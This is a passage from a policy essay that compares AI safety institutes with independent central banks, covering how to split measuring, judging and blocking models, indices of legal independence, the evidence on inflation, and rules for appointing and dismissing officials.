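Kydland and Prescott also assumed that everyone agrees on the aim and knows what each policy will do. AI has no agreed measure of safety, and new evidence may show that a threshold was too strict or too loose. If a government then changes the threshold, outsiders need to see the evidence to tell whether the government is responding to it or doing a company a favour. Similarly, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says that in monetary policy a simple fixed rule can do more damage than discretion when something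 unforeseen happens.

Finally, the inflation model predicts mistakes in only one direction. Politicians nearly always want lower interest rates, but a government regulating AI may be tempted to be too harsh as well as too lenient. The US government blocked Anthropic's models in 2026 while it was feuding with the company. A developer may fear that officials will tighten a rule after it has spent heavily to comply, much as savers fear the 100 percent tax. Appointing unusually cautious evaluators, the equivalent of Rogoff's central banker, would not ease that fear.

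### Published tests for delegation

A commitment problem is not enough to justify delegation, because governments have such problems in almost every area of policy. The economist Alan Blinder noticed this while he was vice chair of the Fed. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), he wrote that his defence of the Fed applied just as well to tax policy, which also requires technical skill and long-term thinking. He sketched an independent tax authority but did not firmly recommend one.

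Blinder compared policies by how much they depend on technical rather than moral judgment, how far ahead officials need to look, and whether the effects are general or fall on particular groups. He found the last criterion hard to apply. Lobbying does the most damage when a policy creates winners and losers, which is a reason to keep such policies away from politicians, but choosing who loses is also the kind of moral judgment politicians are elected to make.

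*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2004) models politicians as wanting to win elections and officials as wanting to look competent to future employers. In the model, officials do better when a task requires rare technical ability, when time inconsistency matters, or when a small group has a lot at stake. An industry can legally influence politicians through campaign contributions, but it generally has to bribe officials, although the prospect of a lucrative job after government service can influence them in a similar way. Politicians do better when public preferences change quickly, when one decision has to fit with many others, or when losers need compensation, such as people whose land a new highway crosses.

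In Alesina and Tabellini's model, politicians choose to keep the tasks that attract contributions and hand over the risky ones, so that somebody else takes the blame for failure. This is a reason for caution when a government offers an AI body a new power. Ministers might give up responsibility for accidents while keeping the power to exempt a favoured company.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets the most demanding test. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he would delegate a task to an independent agency only if the public broadly agrees on its purpose, politicians cannot credibly commit to pursuing that purpose themselves, and the agency will not make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the longer list from his book, which also requires that legislators can state the goal and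 oversee the agency, that its tools are expected to work, and that outside experts can assess it. Society must also be able to give officials enough esteem for them to care about doing the job well.

Tucker is especially strict about vague goals, writing in an article for the Cato Institute that committing to something vague "is hardly commitment at all". An inflation target of 2 percent is specific enough. An instruction to make AI "safe" or "trustworthy" isn't, because officials could justify almost any decision by it. Conflicting goals cause a similar problem. The American Interest's review of Tucker's book *Unelected Power* (2018) argued that a legislature which delegates conflicting goals only moves the political choice somewhere else. CAISI has this problem because it tests models for danger and also defends American companies against foreign regulation.

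### Measuring, judging and blocking

Whether an AI safety institute should be independent depends on which job it is doing. A public body might do at least three, and they meet these tests to very different degrees.

| | Measuring a model | Judging it against a threshold | Blocking its release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Counting the steps of a practice cyberattack that it completes | Deciding whether the result exceeds the legal limit | Ordering the developer to keep it off the market |
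| Can legislators state and monitor the goal? | Mostly, if they can see the methods | Only if the threshold is specific | With difficulty, because nobody sees the harm avoided |
| Does the public agree on the aim? | Broadly, since most people want accurate results | On some extreme dangers | Often not, because safety competes with other aims |
| Who gains and loses? | Companies, indirectly | Companies, more directly | Companies, customers and sometimes whole countries |
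| What might a government be tempted to do? | Hide an awkward result | Reinterpret the threshold | Grant a waiver or punish a company |
| Who should decide? | Independent staff | Independent staff, using a threshold set by politicians | Elected politicians, under a published law |

The case for protection is strongest for measurement. It requires scarce skill, powerful companies care about the results, and measuring alone takes nothing from anyone. It also has a commitment problem much like the one in the inflation model. A government gains by promising to publish every result and then hiding the bad ones. But if people expect this, they suspect the worst when it publishes nothing and put little trust in the good results it does publish. The government gains no lasting advantage, and the public loses reliable information.

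Tucker might object that measurement doesn't need an independent agency in his sense. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argued that expertise can't justify independent power, because experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. A measuring body would work this way. It would need protection for its tests and reports, but not the power over other people's conduct that makes Tucker cautious.

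Tucker calls confidential bank supervision a "trust us" regime, because legislators can't assess the supervisors' work until a bank fails. An AI institute has the same weakness if it reports only to developers and ministers instead of publishing its findings.

Even measuring dangers involves some political choices, notably which ones to study. The Bank of England's arrangement, in which the government sets the inflation target and the Bank decides how to meet it, works fairly well here. Elected politicians can list the dangers in public, and the institute's staff can choose the tests. The staff should also be free to report a danger that nobody thought to list.

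Judging is harder because it combines two tasks that the law should separate. Setting a threshold means deciding how much danger to accept in return for a model's benefits. Blinder pointed out that two members of the Fed's interest rate committee can agree on every forecast and still vote differently because one minds unemployment more. Two AI experts could likewise agree on a model's abilities and disagree about whether to tolerate them. The legislature, or a minister answerable to it, should therefore set the threshold.

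Independent staff can then apply the threshold, provided that it is specific. A threshold such as "completes the whole practice attack in at least half of its attempts" would leave little room for their personal values, but they would have to rely almost entirely on those values to decide whether a model "poses an unacceptable risk". For many dangers, nobody can yet write a good specific threshold. In those cases, the staff should report what they measured and how confident they are, without giving a verdict.

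A published verdict can make a government's promise more believable even if the government keeps the final decision. In the earlier example, the government preferred an expected harm of 6 to a loss of 10 from delay. Suppose that ministers would lose more than 4 in trust and votes if they allowed a model's release against a published verdict. They would then enforce the rule, and a developer that foresaw this would pay for the safeguards. This works only if voters notice and care. CAISSI's tests seem to have had little influence on the US government's decision to block Anthropic's models.

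Blocking a model is the task least suited to an independent agency by Tucker's criteria. It can cost one company billions and give the market to a rival, or upset an ally whose hospitals were about to use the model. Elected governments are better placed to weigh these effects and compensate the losers. Tucker would also forbid independent agencies to impose ruinous fines, and a long ban could be just as ruinous.

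Yet the temptation to break a promise is greatest here, so the economic case for delegation is strongest where the democratic case is weakest. Some democracies do delegate such decisions. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a medicine, but they apply a standard written into law and rely on decades of experience with clinical trials, and an AI body would start without either. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency assesses most new kinds of drug and publishes its opinion, and the European Commission makes the binding decision. The European arrangement is a better starting point for AI. A legislature could later let officials impose a short pause in narrowly defined emergencies, once it had seen how reliable their judgments were.

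### The democratic objection

Critics of central bank independence say it presents political choices as technical ones. Brookings' *Balancing the technocrats* accepts that central banks should carry out policy independently, but argues that a parliament should debate how much inflation a society will tolerate. GlobalCapital's *Autocrats are challenging central bank independence, perhaps rightly* goes further, arguing that unelected officials affected the distribution of wealth. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought large quantities of bonds, which raised asset prices and so helped people who already owned assets.

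The political scientists Sheri Berman and Kathleen McNamara answered Blinder directly in a 1999 essay, reposted on the blog Omnilogy as *Bank on Democracy* (2020). They argued that interest rates are not special, because short-term thinking and lobbying affect countless areas of policy. In their view, anyone unwilling to let technocrats run all these areas should accept democratic control of monetary policy too. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, raised another doubt in a 2017 exchange quoted by Tucker, saying that the time inconsistency argument lost its force when inflation was too low, as it then was. High inflation returned a few years later, but his remark shows that the case for insulating a task from politicians can depend on the problems of the period.

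The objection is stronger for AI. The 1970s left most people disliking high inflation, but there is no comparable agreement about how much danger to accept for faster medical research or cheaper services. The people who benefit may not be the ones harmed by an accident. The experts are few, many have worked for the companies they would judge, and they may share attitudes to risk that most voters would reject. If they are wrong, voters can't replace them. A related argument about accountability recurs in the US Supreme Court's cases on whether presidents may dismiss officials.

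An AI safety institute can have power without issuing orders. If it tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons but ignores the effects of AI on children, it influences which problems legislators take seriously. If its experts officially report that a model is dangerous, they could scare away customers and investors. That could have much the same effect as a ban, even though the experts made the decision and politicians didn't.

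A government can keep measurement independent while leaving decisions to elected politicians, and this can make those politicians more accountable. In a well-run democracy, ministers choose economic policy but not the unemployment figure, which voters need to judge them. The same reasoning applies to AI. When the US administration told its institute in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments, it kept its power to decide but made its decisions harder for others to judge.

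This reply doesn't fully answer the worry about influence. The problem is smaller if politicians set the list of dangers openly and can change it for future tests, but can't withdraw a result they dislike. Staff can also stay close to what they observed, writing "the model completed 17 of 32 steps" rather than "the model is dangerous", which leaves more for a legislature to decide.

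## Measuring legal independence and what it has achieved

Once a legislature has decided which tasks to protect, it has to write the protection into law. Economists have compared central bank statutes since the late 1970s by scoring each one for independence and checking whether countries with higher scores have had lower inflation. The scoring systems are a useful list of clauses for drafters to choose from, but the evidence on what those clauses achieve is weaker than many defenders of central banks assume.

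### Turning a statute into a number

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, devised the index that most later researchers have used or adapted. They read central bank laws from 72 countries, covering 1950 to 1989, and asked 16 questions about each. They coded each answer from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). They deliberately coded only the text of the law, not how governments applied it.

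Four questions cover the bank's chief executive, usually called the governor, and together carry 20 percent of the weight. Three cover policymaking (15 percent), including who wins a dispute between the bank and the government. One covers how much priority the law gives to stable prices (15 percent). The other eight cover limits on the bank's lending to the government (50 percent).

West Germany's law had the highest score of all. In the section on the bank's chief executive, it received 1 for a long term of office, 0.75 because several bodies shared the appointment, 1 because it had no provision for dismissal, and 0 because no rule stopped the chief executive from holding another government post. The average is 0.69, which is multiplied by a weight of 0.20 to add 0.138 to the total.

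In the policy group, the question about disputes counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. The Bundesbank scored 1 on disputes because it had the final word on matters within its legal objectives, and 0 on the government's budget because it had no role in it. It scored 0.67 on who formulates policy, the code for a bank that takes part but has little influence. The weighted average is also 0.67, which adds 0.100. The law made stable prices the bank's overriding aim, so it scored 1 on objectives, which adds another 0.150.

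The law strictly limited ordinary loans to the government and lending through purchases of government bonds, and it specified the terms of lending. Each of these provisions earned two-thirds of the available marks. The law lost marks because it also let public enterprises borrow from the bank and did not forbid the bank to buy bonds directly from the government. The lending provisions add 0.306 to the score, for a total of 0.69.

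| Group of questions | Weight | West Germany: score | West Germany: points | United States: score | United States: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.138 | 0.44 | 0.088 |
| Making policy | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.100 | 0.13 | 0.020 |
| Objectives | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| Limits on lending | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.306 | 0.62 | 0.308 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.69 | | 0.48 |

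The two countries score almost the same on lending, so the gap between them comes from the other three groups. The coders gave the United States 0 on dismissal, the code for a chief executive whom the government can remove unconditionally, even though a president may remove a Fed governor only for cause. This is probably because the protection covers a seat on the Fed's board, while the statute doesn't mention removal from the post of chair. A code of 0.83, for dismissal only on grounds unrelated to policy, would have raised the American total to 0.52. The rule at the centre of the disputes over Jerome Powell and Lisa Cook therefore changes the index by about 0.04.

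Other coders would have reached different totals. In 1998, Gabriel Mangano compared this index with an earlier one by Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini, which had nine criteria and 17 countries in common with it. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues, 2008) quotes his finding that the two teams agreed on every criterion in only one country, Italy. In nearly 60 percent of the countries, they disagreed about whether the central bank could legally buy new bonds from its government. A score of 0.45 is therefore not reliably different from one of 0.40, even though both come from a published legal text.

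### The half of the index that concerns lending

The index gives lending so much weight because it is the most direct way for government control of a central bank to cause inflation. A government that cannot raise enough in taxes or borrow enough from investors can order the bank to create the money. Limits on lending are also easy to write precisely and to check. For example, the index counts a ceiling of up to 15 percent of government revenue as strict, and an auditor can compare such a ceiling with the bank's accounts.

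The weights are based on judgments of plausibility rather than derived from data, and equal weights reportedly gave similar results. Someone designing an AI body should therefore not treat 50 percent as a finding, but can still use the reasoning behind it, which starts from what a government most wants to extract from the institution.

Ministers may want an AI safety institute to issue a favourable finding about a national company's model, or no finding at all, rather than to lend them money. The closest equivalent to a limit on central bank lending would therefore be a limit on ministers' power to withhold, delay or rewrite a report and to exempt a particular model from testing. The law could state this limit almost as concretely as a lending ceiling, for example by requiring the institute to publish within a set number of days. The government also funds the institute, and the 1992 index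 has no item for who controls a central bank's own budget.

The equivalence is imperfect because an illegal loan leaves an entry in the accounts, while an official who persuades a researcher to soften a sentence or skip a test may leave nothing for an auditor to find.

### Newer indices

*Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) kept the four groups of questions but extended coverage to 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. Its data also record whether each reform raised or lowered independence, which helps researchers compare a country with its own past.

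Romelli (2024) uses 42 questions in six equally weighted groups, so limits on lending fall from half of the total to a sixth. He added questions on the bank's finances and on its reporting, including whether it publishes accounts certified by an independent auditor. He reasons that a government finds it harder to capture a bank that discloses more. The reporting questions would transfer to an AI body more easily than the questions on lending.

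An International Monetary Fund paper, *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence*, criticises the 1992 index for leaving out the composition of the board and the bank's control of its finances and budget. It reduces the number of measures to ten and sets their weights by an empirical method instead of by judgement. It also combines the rules about the chief executive into one measure, so that overlapping clauses do not make a statute look stronger than it is.

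These choices affect the rankings. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, found that even indices that build on the 1992 one differ strikingly for some banks. The older indices also remain in use. Höfer and Jaenke (2023) applied four of them to the current laws of 15 industrial countries and the European Central Bank.

### Independence and inflation in rich countries

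Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the most famous result in 1993. They compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988, using an average of two early indices of independence. West Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and average inflation of about 3 percent. Spain and New Zealand had the least independent ones and inflation of about 8 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the correlation across the whole group as nearly perfect. Alesina and Summers found no connection between independence and economic growth or unemployment, so countries appeared to get lower inflation without harming either.

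Alesina and Summers's paper still has a large influence on public debate. In *Should Central Banks Be Independent?*, Hendrickson (2026) says that many people now defending the Fed simply assert that independence is good, while the better contributions cite Alesina and Summers, although the later literature is more nuanced. Alesina and Summers's sample of sixteen countries is too small to separate the effect of a law from the other differences between countries such as Switzerland and Spain.

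Cukierman and his co-authors had data on more countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing. They measured inflation as π/(1 + π), the share of its value that money loses in a year, because a few hyperinflations would have dominated the results if they had used the inflation rate, π, itself. At 100 percent inflation, for example, money loses half its value.

Industrial countries with higher legal independence scores tended to have lower inflation. The estimates for the 1980s imply inflation of about 7.5 percent for a country with Norway's score of 0.17 and about 4 percent for one with West Germany's score of 0.69. The difference is worthwhile, but it does not explain the double-digit inflation that several rich countries had in the 1970s.

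The limits on lending accounted for this result. When Cukierman and colleagues tested the lending questions alone, the relationship with inflation was about as strong as for the whole index. The rules on the chief executive, policymaking and objectives made no significant contribution. The case for long terms or protection from dismissal therefore needs other evidence. The study does not prove that those rules are useless, since the sample was small and the parts of a statute tend to vary together.

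### Developing countries

In the developing countries, the relationship between legal independence and low inflation disappeared. Their laws looked no weaker, since the typical score was about a third in both groups. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua scored above the median yet had some of the highest inflation in the world. Japan scored only 0.18 but had inflation of about 3 percent in the 1980s, which the authors attribute to a finance ministry that itself strongly opposed inflation.

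The authors also surveyed specialists in 23 countries on how closely practice followed the law. The answers showed that central banks were clearly less independent in developing countries than in industrial ones, a difference that did not show up in the statutes. In developing countries, how often governors left office also predicted inflation better than the legal score did.

The paper opens with a children's story in which Frog and Toad try to stop eating cookies. Frog puts the cookies in a box, ties it with string and leaves it on a high shelf, but Toad points out each time that they can undo the step. The paper concludes that some countries similarly give their central banks elaborate legal protections and override them when tempted.

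### Posen's objection

The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that even the result for rich countries might not be caused by the law. In his view, a central bank can keep inflation low only while some powerful group wants low inflation and is willing to defend the bank. He thought this group was usually the financial industry, because inflation reduces the real value of the loans banks have made. The same group would lobby for an independent central bank. The law and the low inflation would then have a common cause, and a country that copied only the law would gain little.

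He tested this with a rough measure of how strongly a country's financial industry would oppose inflation and how easily it could influence policy. The measure included whether commercial banks could also deal in securities, whether the central bank had no role in supervising them, whether the country was a federation, and how fragmented its party system was. It predicted both independence and low inflation, and the legal index explained little more once he controlled for it. But these are indirect signs of what bankers want. Federalism, for instance, could restrain government spending without any help from bankers.

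The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists the influence of such groups among the main problems with the early studies. It also raises the possibility of reverse causation, in which a country creates an independent central bank because it already wants economic stability. Other researchers found that the link between legal independence and inflation weakened or vanished when they controlled for a country's openness to trade or its government deficit.

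Posen's objection is also a warning for AI safety institutes. The inquiry into Powell ended after a senator whose vote mattered refused to let the Fed's nominations proceed, so the Fed had a political defender as well as legal protection. Few people outside the field would notice if an AI safety institute lost its freedom to publish. The companies and hospitals that buy AI systems could defend the institute if they relied on its results, but they have no reason to if it reports only to developers and ministers.

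Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan tried to settle the dispute in 2010 by statistically combining 59 studies. They found that researchers or journals had favoured results in which independence lowers inflation, a distortion known as publication bias. A real effect remained after they corrected for it. But in a separate paper that year, covering more than 100 countries from 1980 to 2005, they found no general relationship between legal independence and inflation.

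### Reform under weak, moderate and strong constraints

Acemoglu and colleagues proposed a model to explain why results vary so much between countries. In it, an organised group, such as companies that want cheap government credit, pays a politician to allow inflation. The group gains g from the first point of inflation, each point harms citizens by h, and the politician loses an extra r after a reform makes the central bank independent. The variable c, between 0 and 1, measures how far elections, courts and the legislature force the politician to consider citizens.

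For each point of inflation, the group must pay the politician (ch + r)/(1 − c). If its gains shrink steadily as inflation rises, then in a simple version of the model inflation settles at

π = g − (ch + r)/(1 − c)

or at zero if this is negative. Suppose that g and h are both 10, and that reform raises r from 0 to 2. With no constraints (c = 0), reform cuts inflation only from 10 to 8, because the group can cheaply compensate the politician for the trouble of getting round the law. With moderate constraints (c = 0.4), it cuts inflation from 3.3 to zero. When c is 0.5 or more, inflation was zero already and reform has nothing to improve.

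The study looked for this pattern in 52 countries between 1972 and 2005, leaving out Africa and the formerly communist countries. It compared each country before and after a major reform, which removes fixed differences between countries, such as a national dislike of inflation. It also grouped the countries using a standard political science index of limits on executive power. Eight had weak constraints, 25 had moderate ones and 19 had strong ones.

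Across all 52 countries, the effect of reform on inflation was small and could have been chance. Inflation was clearly lower after reform in countries with moderate constraints. The estimated drop was about 24 percentage points for a country starting at the sample's average of 58 percent, though a few hyperinflations had pulled that average far above the median of 8 percent. Countries with strong constraints showed no effect. Those with weak constraints usually showed none either, but some estimates pointed to lower inflation, and the difference between this group and the moderate one was often not statistically significant.

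The paper describes these results as correlations. Argentina, for example, tied its currency to the dollar shortly before making its central bank independent, and in several other countries inflation was already falling before the law changed. Inflation was also higher in the middle group than in the group with weak constraints, which the model does not predict.

Zimbabwe is their example of a law with almost nothing to enforce it. A 1995 statute, passed under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, gave the central bank control of its own budget and made low inflation its only objective. Robert Mugabe's government later created money to finance its supporters, and the country fell into hyperinflation. Britain is at the other extreme, because inflation was already low when the Bank of England gained control of interest rates.

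A legal duty for an AI institute to publish its evaluations might achieve more in well-governed countries such as Britain and the United States than central bank reform did, though nobody has tested this. Strong constraints on government kept inflation low in such countries because voters notice rising prices and punish governments for them, but voters cannot see an evaluation that officials have withheld. The US government faces elections, courts and a free press, and it still told its institute to stop publishing assessments in June 2026.

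### The seesaw effect

A successful reform can also move the problem elsewhere. If politicians still need to reward their supporters and can no longer do it through the central bank, they may find another way. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the seesaw effect.

They illustrate this with two Colombian presidents. Misael Pastrana, who took office after a disputed election, built support in the 1970s by directing the central bank to give easy credit to chosen firms and industries, and inflation rose. Ernesto Samper needed support in the mid-1990s after news broke that he had received large sums from the Cali drug cartel. By then the central bank was independent, so he raised public employees' wages and military spending instead. The bank kept interest rates high to offset the effect on prices.

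In their sample, government spending tended to rise after reform in the countries with moderate constraints, where inflation also fell, though the spending result was less robust than the inflation result. In the model, the substitute can be so wasteful that both citizens and the favoured group end up worse off than before the reform.

Control over appointments is another substitute. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* cites case studies of governments that gained influence by dismissing governors early.

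A government could get around rules protecting an AI safety institute in several ways. If it had to publish the institute's findings, it could send sensitive models to a security agency for testing, or stop asking the institute to test them. The American executive order of June 2026 already gave the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies a large part in measuring how well models can hack, even though no statute constrained the government. Drafters could reduce the problem by applying the rules to any public body that evaluates a frontier model before release. Truly secret work would still need an exception, which a government could apply too broadly.

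### Later attempts to isolate cause and effect

Researchers now have dates for hundreds of reforms, but legal scores still rarely change within any one country. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (2026), another International Monetary Fund paper, argues that most studies therefore have to compare different countries, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the law from those of culture and politics. Changes in the law can also hide informal changes in what a bank is free to do. The paper studies 132 changes of governor instead.

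Others have tried to address the problem by tracking reforms year by year. *Dynamic Central Bank Independence Indices and Inflation Rate* (2022) confirmed that legal independence depends partly on economic and political conditions, as Posen's argument implies. After allowing for this, it found that independence reduced inflation in both advanced and developing countries, though it described the results as preliminary.

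SUFE's *Why central bank independence matters* (2025), a Shanghai university's repost of a European Central Bank article, describes a study of 155 central banks over 50 years. Independence reforms reduced inflation most in democracies, in countries with flexible exchange rates, and where the bank had no formal monetary target. The result for democracies fits the idea that legal independence depends on somebody being able to enforce the law. The exchange rate result is also plausible, because a central bank that must hold its currency at a fixed rate has little freedom to set its own policy. The article was originally published by a central bank, which may have an interest in its conclusions.

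One attempt to estimate the causal effect of central bank independence on inflation, using differences in democratic representation, found that independence went with higher inflation in developing economies, apparently because a lack of transparency let central banks pursue other aims. But Eijffinger and de Haan judge that most recent studies of changes in the law find that more independence goes with less inflation.

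Governments have mostly continued to strengthen the laws that protect central bank independence. IMFS (2026), a paper from a monetary research institute in Frankfurt, cites Romelli's count of 35 reforms since 2016 that increased independence and seven that reduced it. It adds that Garriga's data include many reductions over the past two decades, with large differences between regions.

### How much confidence to place in a statute

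Eijffinger and de Haan call legal independence necessary but not sufficient for actual independence. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, but "necessary" seems too strong, since the Fed regained control of interest rates in 1951 without any change in the law. On the evidence, a statute probably helps by a modest and uncertain amount where courts and legislators are able and willing to enforce it.

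In the 1992 study, clauses that set precise limits on a transaction also did better than rules about people or purposes. For an AI institute, a duty to publish by a fixed date is likely to be worth more than a sentence declaring it independent, because a journalist or a judge can tell whether officials have met the deadline. A designer should also ask who would object if the government broke the law, and what the government would do instead if it obeyed.

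Cukierman and his co-authors had four decades of inflation figures for most of their countries, but nobody can yet test this on AI safety institutes, because there are few of them, they are new, and most have no statute that a researcher could score.

More years alone would not solve the problem, because AI safety has no equivalent of the inflation rate. Serious accidents are rare, and they depend on a model's developers and users as well as on whoever tested it. The number of dangerous failures an institute reports would be misleading, since a more independent institute might well report more. Outsiders could track how many evaluations an institute publishes and how quickly, but they would also need to know how many it had completed, which a government that suppresses reports is unlikely to reveal.

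## Appointing and dismissing the people in charge

A politician who cannot give an independent body orders may still be able to choose who runs it. Legislatures can make this harder by giving officials long, staggered terms, putting a committee in charge, sharing the power of appointment, and allowing dismissal only for stated reasons. The 1992 study of central bank laws found no significant link between inflation and the rules on the chief executive, but the record of governors' actual appointments and departures provides better evidence.

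### Long and staggered terms

An official whose term is longer than the electoral cycle can outlast the politician who appointed them. Staggered terms, which end at different times, stop one politician from filling every seat at once. The Fed's board combines the two. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, according to *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling about one of them.

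One of these terms ends on 31 January of each even-numbered year, so a president fills two of the seven seats in four years and four, a majority, in eight. The fourth vacancy comes a little over seven years after a president first takes office.

For a board of n members with staggered terms of T years, an average of 4n/T terms end in any four years.

| Board | Members (n) | Term (T) | Terms ending in four years | Enough for a majority? |
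|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 years | 2 | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 7 years | 2.9 | More often than not |
| Invented five-member board | 5 | 10 years | 2 | No |
| Invented three-member board | 3 | 6 years | 2 | Yes |
| Single director | 1 | 6 years | 0.7 | In two four-year periods out of three |

These figures assume everyone serves a full term, but Fed governors often leave early. Lisa Cook joined the board in 2022 to complete the last two years of a term Janet Yellen had given up. If governors stayed for seven years on average, a president would fill four seats in four years. In August 2025, Trump had appointed two of the sitting governors, not counting Powell, and had nominated a third person to an empty seat. Replacing Cook would have brought his appointees to four.

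An AI evaluation body would struggle to copy the Fed's terms. A five-member board needs ten-year terms to keep a president from appointing a majority in four years, and ten years is a long time in a field where much of what an expert knew in 2023 is already out of date. Members could also earn far more at the companies they evaluate, so many would leave early. Terms of six or seven years are more realistic, but the law would then need another safeguard to stop one government from filling the board with its allies.

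Terms of any length should not be renewable, because a member who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please the government. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term for this reason.

### Committees and shared appointments

Most central banks now set interest rates by committee. The economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan compared group and individual decisions by having Princeton students run a simulated economy, in which they had to notice a change in conditions and adjust the interest rate. Groups of five made better decisions than individuals and were no slower. The experiment involved no political pressure, but a committee also helps resist it, because a government has to win over several people instead of one.

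In 2025, Trump appointed Stephen Miran, his chief economic adviser, to a vacant seat on the Federal Reserve's board, and Miran kept his White House post while on unpaid leave. At each of his first three meetings, he voted for a larger rate cut than his colleagues wanted, and lost. The committee that sets interest rates has twelve votes, and five belong to the heads of regional reserve banks, whom the president does not appoint.

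A committee is less suited to running laboratory tests, because they need someone in charge day to day. In an AI safety institute, a director could manage the testing while a board decided disputes about what to test and publish.

Sharing the power of appointment is the most promising substitute for very long terms. In Germany, the federal government nominates half of the Bundesbank's executive board, and the upper house of parliament, which represents the states, nominates the other half. In the United States, the Senate has to confirm Fed governors, which gave Senator Thom Tillis leverage over the Powell investigation. Sharing the power can also lead to deadlock, which can leave seats empty for months. US law reduces this problem by letting Fed governors stay on after their terms end until a successor arrives.

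### How often governors leave

Economists measure the turnover of central bank governors as the average number of changes per year. In the data that Cukierman and his co-authors collected for 1950 to 1989, Iceland's rate was 0.03, or about one change in the whole period. Argentina's was 0.93, or a new governor roughly every 13 months. The researchers suggested that a rate above about 0.2 to 0.25 is a warning sign, because governors then typically stay no longer than one electoral cycle.

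Low turnover is harder to interpret, since a governor who always does what the government wants may keep the job for decades. So Cukierman and Steven Webb later counted how often a governor left within six months of a change of government. These departures were much more common in developing countries than in industrial ones, and the countries with the most of them tended to have higher inflation.

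Developing countries with high turnover of central bank governors also tend to have high inflation, but the inflation is partly a cause of the turnover. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan followed governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation made governors more likely to lose their jobs. Sturm and de Haan had found earlier that the link between turnover and inflation in developing countries depended heavily on a few cases of very high inflation.

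Financial market data help somewhat with this problem because markets react within a day. Christoph Moser and Dreher studied 20 emerging markets and found that currencies, shares and government bonds tended to lose value on the day a government announced a new governor. Slowly rising inflation cannot explain a fall on that day, though bad news that arrived with the announcement might.

These measures would be easy to apply to an AI institute, but they are unreliable for institutes with short histories, because a single bad year can produce an alarming turnover rate. The US centre had three heads between April and July 2026, one of whom served four days.

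### Turkey's dismissals

Turkey is the clearest recent example of what can happen when a president dismisses central bank governors over interest rates. In July 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, a decree let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appoint the bank's governor and weakened the protection of the governor's term. Erdoğan believes that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what nearly all economists believe.

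In July 2019 President Erdoğan dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the bank's main rate at 24 percent, and said openly that the governor had not followed instructions on interest rates. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut the rate to 8.25 percent in less than a year. The lira slid, and in November 2020 Erdoğan replaced Uysal with Naci Ağbal, a former finance minister and political ally. Ağbal raised the rate to 19 percent. Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase, and the lira fell by as much as 15 percent when markets opened.

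The president could also dismiss members of the bank's monetary policy committee. In October 2021 he removed three of them, and a week later the committee cut the interest rate by two percentage points. By the end of the year the rate was 14 percent, and the lira had lost more than 40 percent of its value against the dollar since January. Official inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed a new governor, who raised the rate from 8.5 to 45 percent in about eight months.

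The pandemic and the war in Ukraine raised prices everywhere, but inflation in the euro area peaked at less than 11 percent, so these shocks explain only a small part of Turkey's inflation. The dismissals probably did less damage than the rate cuts that followed, but they made those cuts possible and showed investors that any governor who reversed the cuts might be dismissed too. Turkey kept its high score on the index of legal independence throughout.

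### Choosing a sympathetic governor

A government that cannot dismiss a governor can wait for a vacancy and appoint an ally. Henry Chappell, Thomas Havrilesky and Rob Roy McGregor studied votes on the Fed's interest rate committee and concluded in 1993 that presidents influenced policy mainly through appointments. Governors appointed by Democrats tended to favour lower rates than those appointed by Republicans. The political scientist Christopher Adolph similarly found that central bankers from private finance preferred lower inflation than those from government departments.

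Some political influence over appointments is legitimate, since voters elect presidents who have economic views. It becomes a way round the law, and another form of the seesaw effect, when governments use it to regain control they have just given up. Vasso Ioannidou and co-authors gathered biographies of governors in dozens of countries and reported that politically connected appointments often followed reforms that strengthened legal independence, and that these appointments weakened independence in practice.

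Yet appointees sometimes disappoint the politicians who chose them. In 1951, shortly after the accord, President Truman put William McChesney Martin, a Treasury official, in charge of the Fed. When Martin later raised interest rates, Truman is said to have called him a traitor. Trump wrote in December 2025 that nobody who disagreed with him would ever become chair of the Fed. He then chose Kevin Warsh, and the Fed raised rates under him in September 2026.

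One rate rise is weak evidence, because the chair has one vote in twelve and economic conditions may have left the committee little choice. But Warsh, like Martin, could not easily be removed by the president. Ağbal, also an ally who raised interest rates, was dismissed after four months. Protection from dismissal therefore seems to matter even when a government can appoint whomever it wants.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

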